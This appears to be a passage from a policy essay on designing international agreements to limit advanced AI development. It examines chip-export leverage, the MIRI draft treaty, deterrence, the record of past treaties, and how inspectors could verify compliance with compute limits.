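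Agreements that supply chips in return for security promises come closer to rewarded accession. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI partnership in which the Emirates promised to align its security rules with American ones and stop American technology from reaching third countries. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The United States can refuse later shipments, so it keeps leverage after the first chips arrive. But it uses that leverage mainly to keep chips away from China, and the buyers have not promised to limit what they build. Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains that the United States and several partners signed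 in December 2025, is not legally binding.

Six American technology companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, promising internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it and it places no obligation on any state.

### The MIRI draft

The most detailed proposal for a binding treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. It would halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans until someone can show how to build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable.

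The draft would forbid new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the upper limit allows. People could keep using existing models. Because better methods can make a small run more productive, the draft would also ban some research on algorithms.

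Under the proposed agreement, nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members would have to help find existing chips, track new ones and show what the chips are running. The United States and China could also use their own intelligence agencies to check each other's compliance.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing advanced AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, a third country would probably reach the same point within a couple of years. Their draft agreement therefore needs almost every state with the means to build advanced AI to join. The United States and China would lead the coalition and initially form its Executive Council. Scher and colleagues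 expect most other governments to join once they understand the danger. The coalition would offer hesitant governments security and access to computing for permitted uses. If persuasion failed, it would impose sanctions, visa bans and controls on chip exports. As a last resort, it would disrupt a project that was approaching superintelligence.

Disruption would threaten anyone who built a forbidden system, whether inside or outside the coalition, whereas the penalty in Verdier's nuclear model applies only to states that stay out. A state that withdrew would therefore gain little freedom, because it would face the same sanctions as other outsiders and the same threat of disruption. Withdrawal would still be serious if the state had enough chips to finish its project before the coalition reacted.

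The design works much less well for its two leaders. Together they could put great pressure on Brazil or France, but no coalition could force either leader to join. If one leader cheated, the other could resume its own programme, impose sanctions or attack, but any of these would probably end the agreement. Pressure on smaller states also depends on the leaders continuing to cooperate, as the superpowers did in Coe and Vaynman's account of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

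Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They also acknowledge that it would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, would hurt industry and financial markets, might expose secrets to foreign inspectors, and could create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They judge these drawbacks smaller than the danger of a race, and propose intermediate steps for governments that are not ready for the full treaty.

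### Other plans and what became of them

Some earlier proposals relied more on trade than on prohibition. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues suggested an international body that would certify whether each country regulated AI properly. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries or to sell those countries specialised chips. Because a country could lose its certificate, the pressure to comply would continue after certification, much as it does with the Financial Action Task Force's lists. The plan needs enough large economies to join at the start, because losing access to a few small markets would put little pressure on other countries.

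*Chips for Peace* (2024), by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own AI, share its benefits with other countries and keep dangerous systems from spreading. They would use their control of chips to get other countries to join. The name refers to "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer of civilian nuclear technology, which was a forerunner of the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

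The United States briefly tried a similar approach. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have let close allies buy advanced chips with few restrictions, limited sales to most other countries, and barred sales to China. A country under a limit could double its allowance by signing an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with American ones. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply with it, and turned to separate deals such as the one with the Emirates. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip, a type the United States had restricted for years, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. The United States did not ask China for any commitment on AI safety in exchange.

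A conditional treaty would require less of states at the start. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed one in 2025 that would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. National AI safety institutes would examine these models, and the security and management of the companies building them, and could stop development if they found the risk unacceptable. A sceptical government might join more readily because it would expect development never to be stopped. But the treaty would also be worse at screening out states that do not intend to comply. A government that thinks the danger imaginary and one that intends to ignore the inspectors could both sign, and other states could not tell them apart until an institute ordered a halt.

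### Where leverage comes from

| Source of leverage | Who holds most of it | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | The United States, with Taiwan, where most of them are made | Smuggling, rented computing abroad, and Chinese chips |
| Machines for making chips | The Netherlands, Japan and the United States | Chinese substitutes; costs to the companies that sell them |
| Gallium, rare earths and other critical minerals | China | New mines and refineries elsewhere |
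| Market access and financial sanctions | The United States, the EU and China | Retaliation; use for other purposes |
| Sabotage or force | States with strong intelligence services and armed forces | Hidden or protected sites; fear of war |
| Shared fear of accidents | Nobody in particular | Disagreement about how likely they are |

Chips get the most attention because training a leading model takes thousands of them and few companies can make them. As of 20 November 2026, the most advanced chip China could buy was the H200, which Bessent called Nvidia's second-tier chip, and each sale needed a licence. Trump has suggested allowing sales of the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist.

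On 16 November the Commerce Department also moved to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centres. Its rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

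These controls give the United States something to offer in a future agreement, but the offer may be worth less than it seems. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right on both points, China is accepting worse chips now so that the United States cannot cut off its supply later. A state has more reason to make this trade the more often others use such leverage against it.

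The form of the reward also affects how much leverage it gives. A chip that a Chinese company has bought keeps working if China then breaks its promises, whereas a supplier can switch off rented computing within hours. If the United States ever traded chips for safety commitments, renting them out would preserve more leverage than selling them. Its November rule closes off some of that rented access, understandably, since China currently gives nothing in return.

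If the United States tightened chip controls to force China into an AI treaty, China could bring back its ban on mineral exports. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need. Many observers saw the ban as retaliation for chip controls. China later suspended it and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, shortly after the current trade truce ends, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Sales for American military use remain forbidden.

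Chinese law could also discourage companies from complying with American sanctions. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* describes an official American warning that new Chinese rules may let the authorities seize the assets of firms that obey American sanctions or export controls. China replied that the rules do not target any particular country.

Sanctions and tariffs are also limited because governments want to use them for many things at once. In late November the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity. It could offer to lift such a tariff in return for an AI agreement, but would then have to give up what it wanted on manufacturing.

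### The case for racing, and shared fear

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the argument for refusing any limit and then argues against it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as the best humans at every intellectual task. Advocates of racing think the first state to control it could dominate all the others, and many fear that an authoritarian state would use it to end free elections and keep power permanently.

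On this view, two rivals face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these numbers only to rank the outcomes, but the numbers can also illustrate what an agreement would need.

Suppose that both states promise restraint but one races in secret, which is worth 4 to it if undetected. With probability p, the other state discovers the violation and starts racing too, which leaves each with 2. The violator's expected payoff is 4(1 − p) + 2p, or 4 − 2p. Keeping the promise is worth 3, so the agreement holds if p is at least 0.5. But a head start in AI may be hard to undo. If the violator would still get 3.5 after discovery, its expected payoff is 4 − 0.5p, which is more than 3 even when discovery is certain. Inspection alone could then never sustain the agreement, and the violator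 would have to face a separate penalty.

Fear of accidents also changes states' incentives. If racing might produce a system that nobody can control, winning is worth less. Suppose the value of racing alone falls from 4 to 2.5, while mutual restraint is still worth 3. Restraint is then the best response to restraint, and each government mainly needs reassurance that the other is holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the risks of a race, which include loss of control, misuse and preventive war, make racing a bad choice even for the likely winner. They concede that racing may be warranted for a state that is certain its rival will race, but they think such certainty is unjustified, partly because a state can influence what its rival does.

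Shared fear is the only source of leverage that would make reluctant states willing to join, and the only one that works equally well on the United States and China. It is also the least dependable, because governments would have to fear the same thing at the same time, and a leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated will still see the original dilemma.

### Objections from Washington and Beijing

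Trump calls AI "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements", and opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of it. Bessent argues more specifically that keeping the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models already used in cyberattacks. This argument has some force, since a limit on new models would also limit the tools defenders can build. It is weaker when applied to accidents, because a lead over China does not protect Americans from a system that their own companies fail to control. American policy could change. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

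Another objection is that an agreement would favour whichever party is less scrupulous. In the example above, American journalists, whistleblowers and courts might give China an 80% chance of discovering an American violation, while Chinese secrecy might give the United States only a 40% chance of discovering a Chinese one. The United States would expect 2.4 from cheating and comply, while China would expect 3.2 and cheat. MIRI's draft relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers, which would probably reveal less in China. Its stronger answer is that large stocks of chips are hard to hide in any country, though this is less reassuring if better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous system needs. Chinese officials could raise the same objection about the United States, which has more advanced chips and so has more to cheat with.

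China's stated objections concern American controls more than AI safety. In Shenzhen, Xi called on both countries to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). His foreign and commerce ministries had just condemned the new chip rule. Under a treaty that left the controls in place, China would have to accept limits while already at a disadvantage, and show its remaining chips to inspectors from the country trying to restrict its access to chips. If the United States lifted the controls to win China's agreement, it would give up the main thing it could later withhold.

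### Deterrence instead of a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that does not require reluctant states to join an agreement. They expect that if one state came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. Each state would know this and hold back. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

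Deterrence does not require governments to sign anything, so none can join insincerely, and the threat does not end when a treaty's sponsors lose interest. But it shares many of a treaty's difficulties. Rivals would still have to find out how far a project had advanced, and without agreed inspections they would have to rely on spies. They would also need a shared idea of how much progress justifies an attack. AI improves gradually, without an event as obvious as a nuclear explosion, so a government might strike too late or bomb a harmless data centre.

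Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also count preventive war among the dangers of a race. They favour cooperation, with carefully designed deterrence as a possible supplement. MIRI's draft also combines cooperation with deterrence, since it keeps disruption in reserve. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether states should negotiate limits and inspections before threatening to attack, or rely on the threat and hope that everyone interprets it the same way.

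## What the evidence implies for an AI agreement

Most of the evidence on reluctant members comes from weaker states under pressure from stronger ones. The EU set terms for candidates much poorer than most of its members, and the United States pressed South Korea while American troops were defending it. An AI agreement would involve weaker states too, but the United States and China, whose participation matters most, can resist pressure and apply it to others. A finding that holds for a country that imports its chips may not hold for either of them.

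### States that depend on imported chips

South Korea in the 1970s is the closest precedent for a country such as the United Arab Emirates or Malaysia, whose data centres run on foreign chips. South Korea needed equipment and loans from governments that wanted it to give up its nuclear weapons programme, and they could withhold both. A government that supplies chips has similar leverage over a buyer that wants the next generation of chips.

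However, South Korea's possible suppliers were mostly American allies, so Washington could pressure them too. A country that cannot buy American chips may turn to Chinese ones as those improve. South Korea also needed years to build the plants for a bomb. A country that already has thousands of chips could start a forbidden training run almost at once, and cancelling its next shipment would not stop the run. A supplier may also overlook violations by a good customer, as the United States did when Saudi Arabia went without a nuclear safeguards agreement.

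The entry requirements that the IMF and the EU used should work well in an AI agreement. Before its first shipment of chips, a country could register the chips it already has, admit inspectors and set up an office to run the controls. Governments unwilling to do this would stay out, and joining might still restrain the others, since a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them, as Simmons and Hopkins argued. The estimated effects of the IMF's payments rule can't be applied to an AI agreement, because they describe governments that accepted the rule voluntarily, and a limit on AI could demand much more of a government than a rule on foreign currency.

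### The United States and China

Nobody has the power over either leader that the EU has over a candidate for membership, so the main penalty for cheating would be that the other leader stops complying too. The best precedents are therefore bargains between rivals, and their record is mixed. Members of the Washington Naval Treaty broke its limits repeatedly, while the treaties at the end of the Cold War removed thousands of weapons. These cases are too few and too different to show how often a leader would cheat on an AI agreement.

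The good record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is encouraging mainly as evidence of how smaller states would behave under an AI agreement. The treaty's sponsors kept their own nuclear weapons, whereas a limit on AI training would restrict its sponsors most, because they have the most advanced models. The research on whether treaty members sought nuclear weapons is therefore a better guide to what Brazil would do than to what the United States would do.

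AI agreements that carry no penalties would likely have the same poor record as human rights treaties. A government could join a convention on responsible AI for the good publicity and change nothing. The comparison is weaker for a limit on dangerous AI training, because a secret violation could endanger other states and give them a reason to retaliate.

Both leaders would also have to control private companies. In the shell-company experiment, firms in some of the countries that had helped write the rules were among the worst at following them. Few companies can train the most advanced models, so governments could supervise them more closely than they can the thousands of small firms that register companies. More businesses rent out computing power, and researchers could test them as in the experiment, by posing as customers who want a large amount but will not say who they are.

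A government could also become reluctant after joining. The IMF's payments rule still restrained new left-wing governments that inherited it, though less than it had restrained their predecessors. A president who inherits a limit on AI and thinks it a mistake would have far more to gain by breaking it than those governments had by breaking the IMF's rule.

### The average record of treaties

The broadest review of the evidence, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), covers treaties of many kinds, whatever their members' reasons for joining. The researchers searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects statistically. Only 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

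Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. The Convention on the Rights of the Child was even associated with more child labour. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a policy brief by Poirier and Hoffman, suggests that repressive governments may have signed human rights treaties to gain diplomatic rewards, while facing few consequences for breaking them. Nielsen and Simmons found little sign of such rewards, though governments may still have hoped for them.

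For treaties outside trade and finance, the team compared four features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency, and enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Only enforcement was associated with better results, as the incentive condition would predict. An AI agreement that relied on inspections and published reports would therefore need penalties as well.

In the Nautilus interview *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier says that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms. A likely reason is that a country can respond to a broken trade promise by raising its own tariffs, even if the treaty has no enforcement mechanism. The United States and China could similarly respond to a violation of an AI agreement by resuming their own training, but a country without advanced AI could not.

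Studies that measured treaties' effects from signing found the largest effects. *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, an article by Hoffman for Democracy Without Borders, reports much smaller effects when measured from ratification and none when measured from entry into force. Hoffman takes this as evidence that treaties work more through persuasion and shared norms than through law. But governments may also change early to prepare for membership, as EU candidates did.

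The review is an uncertain guide to AI agreements. It compares studies of very different outcomes by converting each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. This measures how clearly a study detected an effect, not how large the effect was. An effect of 1 with a standard error of 0.25 scores 4, while an effect of 10 with a standard error of 5 scores 2. Weapons programmes are so rare that the effect of even a valuable security treaty could be hard to detect, which would give it a low score.

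The finding on enforcement could also be a selection effect, because governments may accept penalties most readily in treaties they already expect to keep. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the review's protocol, shows that the team planned to compare enforcement mechanisms from the start. That makes it less likely that they picked a striking result from many comparisons, but the selection problem remains. The review also excluded bilateral treaties, and a first agreement between the United States and China would probably be bilateral.

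### When the penalty comes too late

A penalty for a forbidden training run also has to arrive in time. If the run takes four months and produces a model so powerful that nobody can then punish its owner, but detection always takes six months, a penalty of any size will fail to deter because the cheat expects to escape it. If outsiders could still impose sanctions after six months, a large enough penalty would deter cheating, although it could not undo the advantage a cheat had gained.

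Faster detection changes the result. Let the gain from the run be 100 and the penalty 150, and let q be the probability that outsiders detect the run and respond before it ends. The state complies if

100(1 − q) ≤ 150q,

which means that q must be at least 0.4. If detection always takes three months and the response is immediate, q is 1 and the state complies.

Detection that takes six months on average is much better than detection that always takes six. Suppose inspectors have a one-in-six chance of discovering the run each month. They will need six months on average, but their chance of discovering it within four months is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or 52%. If governments respond at once, a penalty of about 93 is enough to deter cheating. If they need two months to agree on a response, only a discovery in the first two months leaves time to stop the run. The chance of that is 31%, and the penalty has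 to rise to 227.

Inspectors could save time by halting suspicious computing before proving a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists temporary pauses among the possible responses to ambiguous evidence, along with requests for clarification and focused investigations. Pauses caused by false alarms would be expensive, and a government might refuse to obey one, though its refusal would also be a warning of a possible violation.

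Paying benefits in instalments can deter cheating even when detection is slow. Suppose outsiders offer a state benefits worth 360, and the state would gain 100 from a forbidden run. The outsiders would discover the run after six months, and their only response would be to stop paying. If they pay everything on the day the state joins, it loses nothing by cheating. If they pay 10 a month for three years, a state that starts cheating immediately loses the last 30 payments, worth 300, so it does better to comply. The incentive fades as the payments run out. With 15 months left, a state that started cheating would lose only nine payments, worth 90. The benefits therefore have to continue for as long as the limit does.

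Providing benefits in instalments deters cheating only if the state still wants them once it has the forbidden model. Access to foreign AI may be worth little to a country that has just built something better. If the benefits lost 80% of their value, the 300 at stake would fall to 60 and the state would cheat. Energy supplies or access to export markets would probably hold their value better.

The figures of four and six months are invented. But Baker and colleagues observe that developing a frontier model, one of the most advanced of its time, tends to take several months, while nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors have missed secret programmes for years. An AI agreement would need much faster detection than those inspectors achieved.

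### What inspectors could observe

Most proposals start with chips, which have fewer other uses than electricity. Baker and colleagues consider how to check work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Their working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, has not yet been peer reviewed.

Inspectors would have to check that a company used its declared chips as it claimed and that this use was allowed, and also find any undeclared use of those chips and any hidden chips. A cheat will choose whichever violation is hardest to detect. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 90% of the time, undeclared use of a known data centre 80% of the time and a hidden data centre 20% of the time, they would catch a cheat only about 20% of the time.

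Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) examines how the United States and China could check each other's compliance. The table combines its assessment with that of Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras | How many chips a known site holds and whether any leave | Possible now | Requires access to sensitive sites |
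| Location checks built into chips | Roughly where each chip is | Needs chips that resist tampering better | A stolen digital key would let someone fake the location |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether a site's activity matches its declared work | Needs research | Power use alone is a poor guide to what chips are doing |
| Records of computation | Which models a company trained or ran, and on what data | Needs research and secure facilities | Both sides must trust the facility that checks them |
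| Devices that read traffic between chips | Whether chips did only the declared work | Needs research | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations of almost any kind | Nearly ready | Loyal staff may keep quiet or lie |
| National intelligence | Violations of almost any kind | In use | Other governments cannot easily check the findings |

Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. A state could spread a training run over many sites, so even a site with 5,000 chips might matter. Servers around the world could locate a chip by sending it signals and timing its replies, since a quick reply means the chip must be near the server. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key to prove its identity.

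Inspectors could check a record of computation by rerunning parts of the computation and comparing the results with the record. They would do this in a facility secure enough that neither government could steal the other's models. Power readings would help them estimate the total work a data centre had done, and so whether the declared work accounted for all of it.

Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but a slow link to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, because sending text takes little bandwidth, but it could not efficiently join a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

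A more ambitious plan is to attach a second processor to each AI chip, in a tamper-resistant case, to record or restrict what the chip does. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Each government would suspect the other of building in a secret flaw. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that each side could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different results.

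Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose extensively testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a manufacturer had compromised 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. If it had compromised only 100, the chance would be about 10%. Those odds may be acceptable for preventing large training runs, which need many chips, but they are less reassuring for preventing theft, because a single compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model.

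Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could evade the hardware methods until research has progressed substantially. Scher and Thiergart think verification is probably feasible even at short notice if governments give inspectors enough physical access. An early agreement would therefore depend heavily on inspectors, informants and spies. Access would be easier to secure in chip-dependent states than in the leading states, the United States and China, because a supplier can make it a condition of sale. The two leaders would have to let a rival's inspectors into the buildings that hold their most valuable secrets.

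Verification will also get harder as better chips and training methods make it possible to reach the same capability with fewer chips or in less time. If the run in the earlier example took two months instead of four, a one-in-six monthly chance of detection would mean catching only 31% of runs before they finished, even if governments responded immediately. Baker and colleagues conclude that limits on a fixed amount of computation or a particular capability probably cannot hold indefinitely. Their more modest aim is to give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before they spread.

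### Choosing the terms

The evidence favours leverage that lasts after a state joins. Renting out computing power, or selling chips that stop working when their licences lapse, would provide more of it than selling ordinary chips. But a government that accepted licensed chips would be letting foreigners switch off part of its economy. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc could exploit flaws in a licence system to restrict another's chips in unexpected ways. China would almost certainly refuse an American licence, and a smaller state might accept one only until it found another supplier. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would make abuse less likely, but a violator's friends could then protect it, as Russia protected Syria.

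Benefits that depend on continued compliance give a state a reason to keep complying. But if the benefit is chips, the state could also use them to cheat. Access to models that run in the supplier's data centres avoids this problem. The recipient would then need assurance that the supplier was keeping its commitments, and Baker and colleagues think verification could show whether answers came from the promised model. This assurance matters because disappointed recipients, as North Korea and Libya were, have less reason to comply.

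Domestic bodies with a stake in the treaty could defend it after foreign governments lose interest. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* examines a World Health Organization code on recruiting foreign health workers. Four years after the code was adopted, most of the people researchers consulted in four rich countries reported no significant policy change because of it. To explain this, the researchers drew on earlier work by Hoffman and John-Arne Røttingen, who argued that international agreements need suitable incentives, ways to promote compliance, and well-resourced groups that press for action.

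An AI agreement could meet the last condition by giving national AI safety institutes legal powers and secure budgets, or by creating business for companies that audit data centres. But AI developers and armed forces may oppose the limits, and they are already organised and have far more money than any inspectorate. An authoritarian government could close an institute that embarrassed it. These bodies are therefore more likely to help in a country where courts and legislators can protect them.

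A notice period for withdrawal gives other members time to react. If a state gives three months' notice, waits until the period ends, and then begins a four-month training run, the others have seven months before the run finishes. With twelve months' notice, they would have sixteen. But if the state expels the inspectors and starts the run on the day it gives notice, the others have four months, however long the notice period is. The notice period is therefore useful only if inspectors can stay until it ends and the other members would punish their expulsion.

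A long notice period could also deter states from joining, because they would fear having to wait while a rival raced ahead. An exception for a serious violation by another member would reduce that fear, but it would also encourage a government that wanted to leave to accuse another member of cheating.

Whether an AI agreement should have a small, willing membership or a wide, pressured one depends on what outsiders would do. Poirier says that treaties negotiated among fewer than about five countries seemed to have larger effects than those with hundreds. This may be because small groups agree on stricter terms, or because they consist of like-minded states that would have behaved well anyway. But a small agreement on a dangerous technology leaves all other states free to build it.

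Suppose fifteen countries have enough chips for a dangerous training run and decide independently whether to start one. Five willing countries form an agreement. Each of them has a 1% chance of starting a run in a given year, and each of the ten outsiders has a 10% chance. The probability of at least one run that year is 67%. If pressure brings in the other ten and cuts their chance to 4% each, the probability falls to 37%, even though the pressured members are four times as likely to cheat as the willing ones. The wide agreement would be worse only if distrust of the new members raised each willing member's chance above about 13%.

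A wide agreement may also end up with weaker terms, because more governments have to accept them. A small group could avoid this by writing the treaty first and then inviting others to join on those terms, as the EU does. Under Chayes and Chayes's theory, states that had no say in the terms should comply less well, although the EU's post-communist members complied well when the reward was large.

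The agreement might not need every country. Scher and Thiergart point out that concentrating AI computing in fewer countries, for example through export controls, reduces the number of governments that must take part. Pressure could then focus on countries with large data centres. But countries that could not buy chips would have a grievance and a strong reason to make their own.
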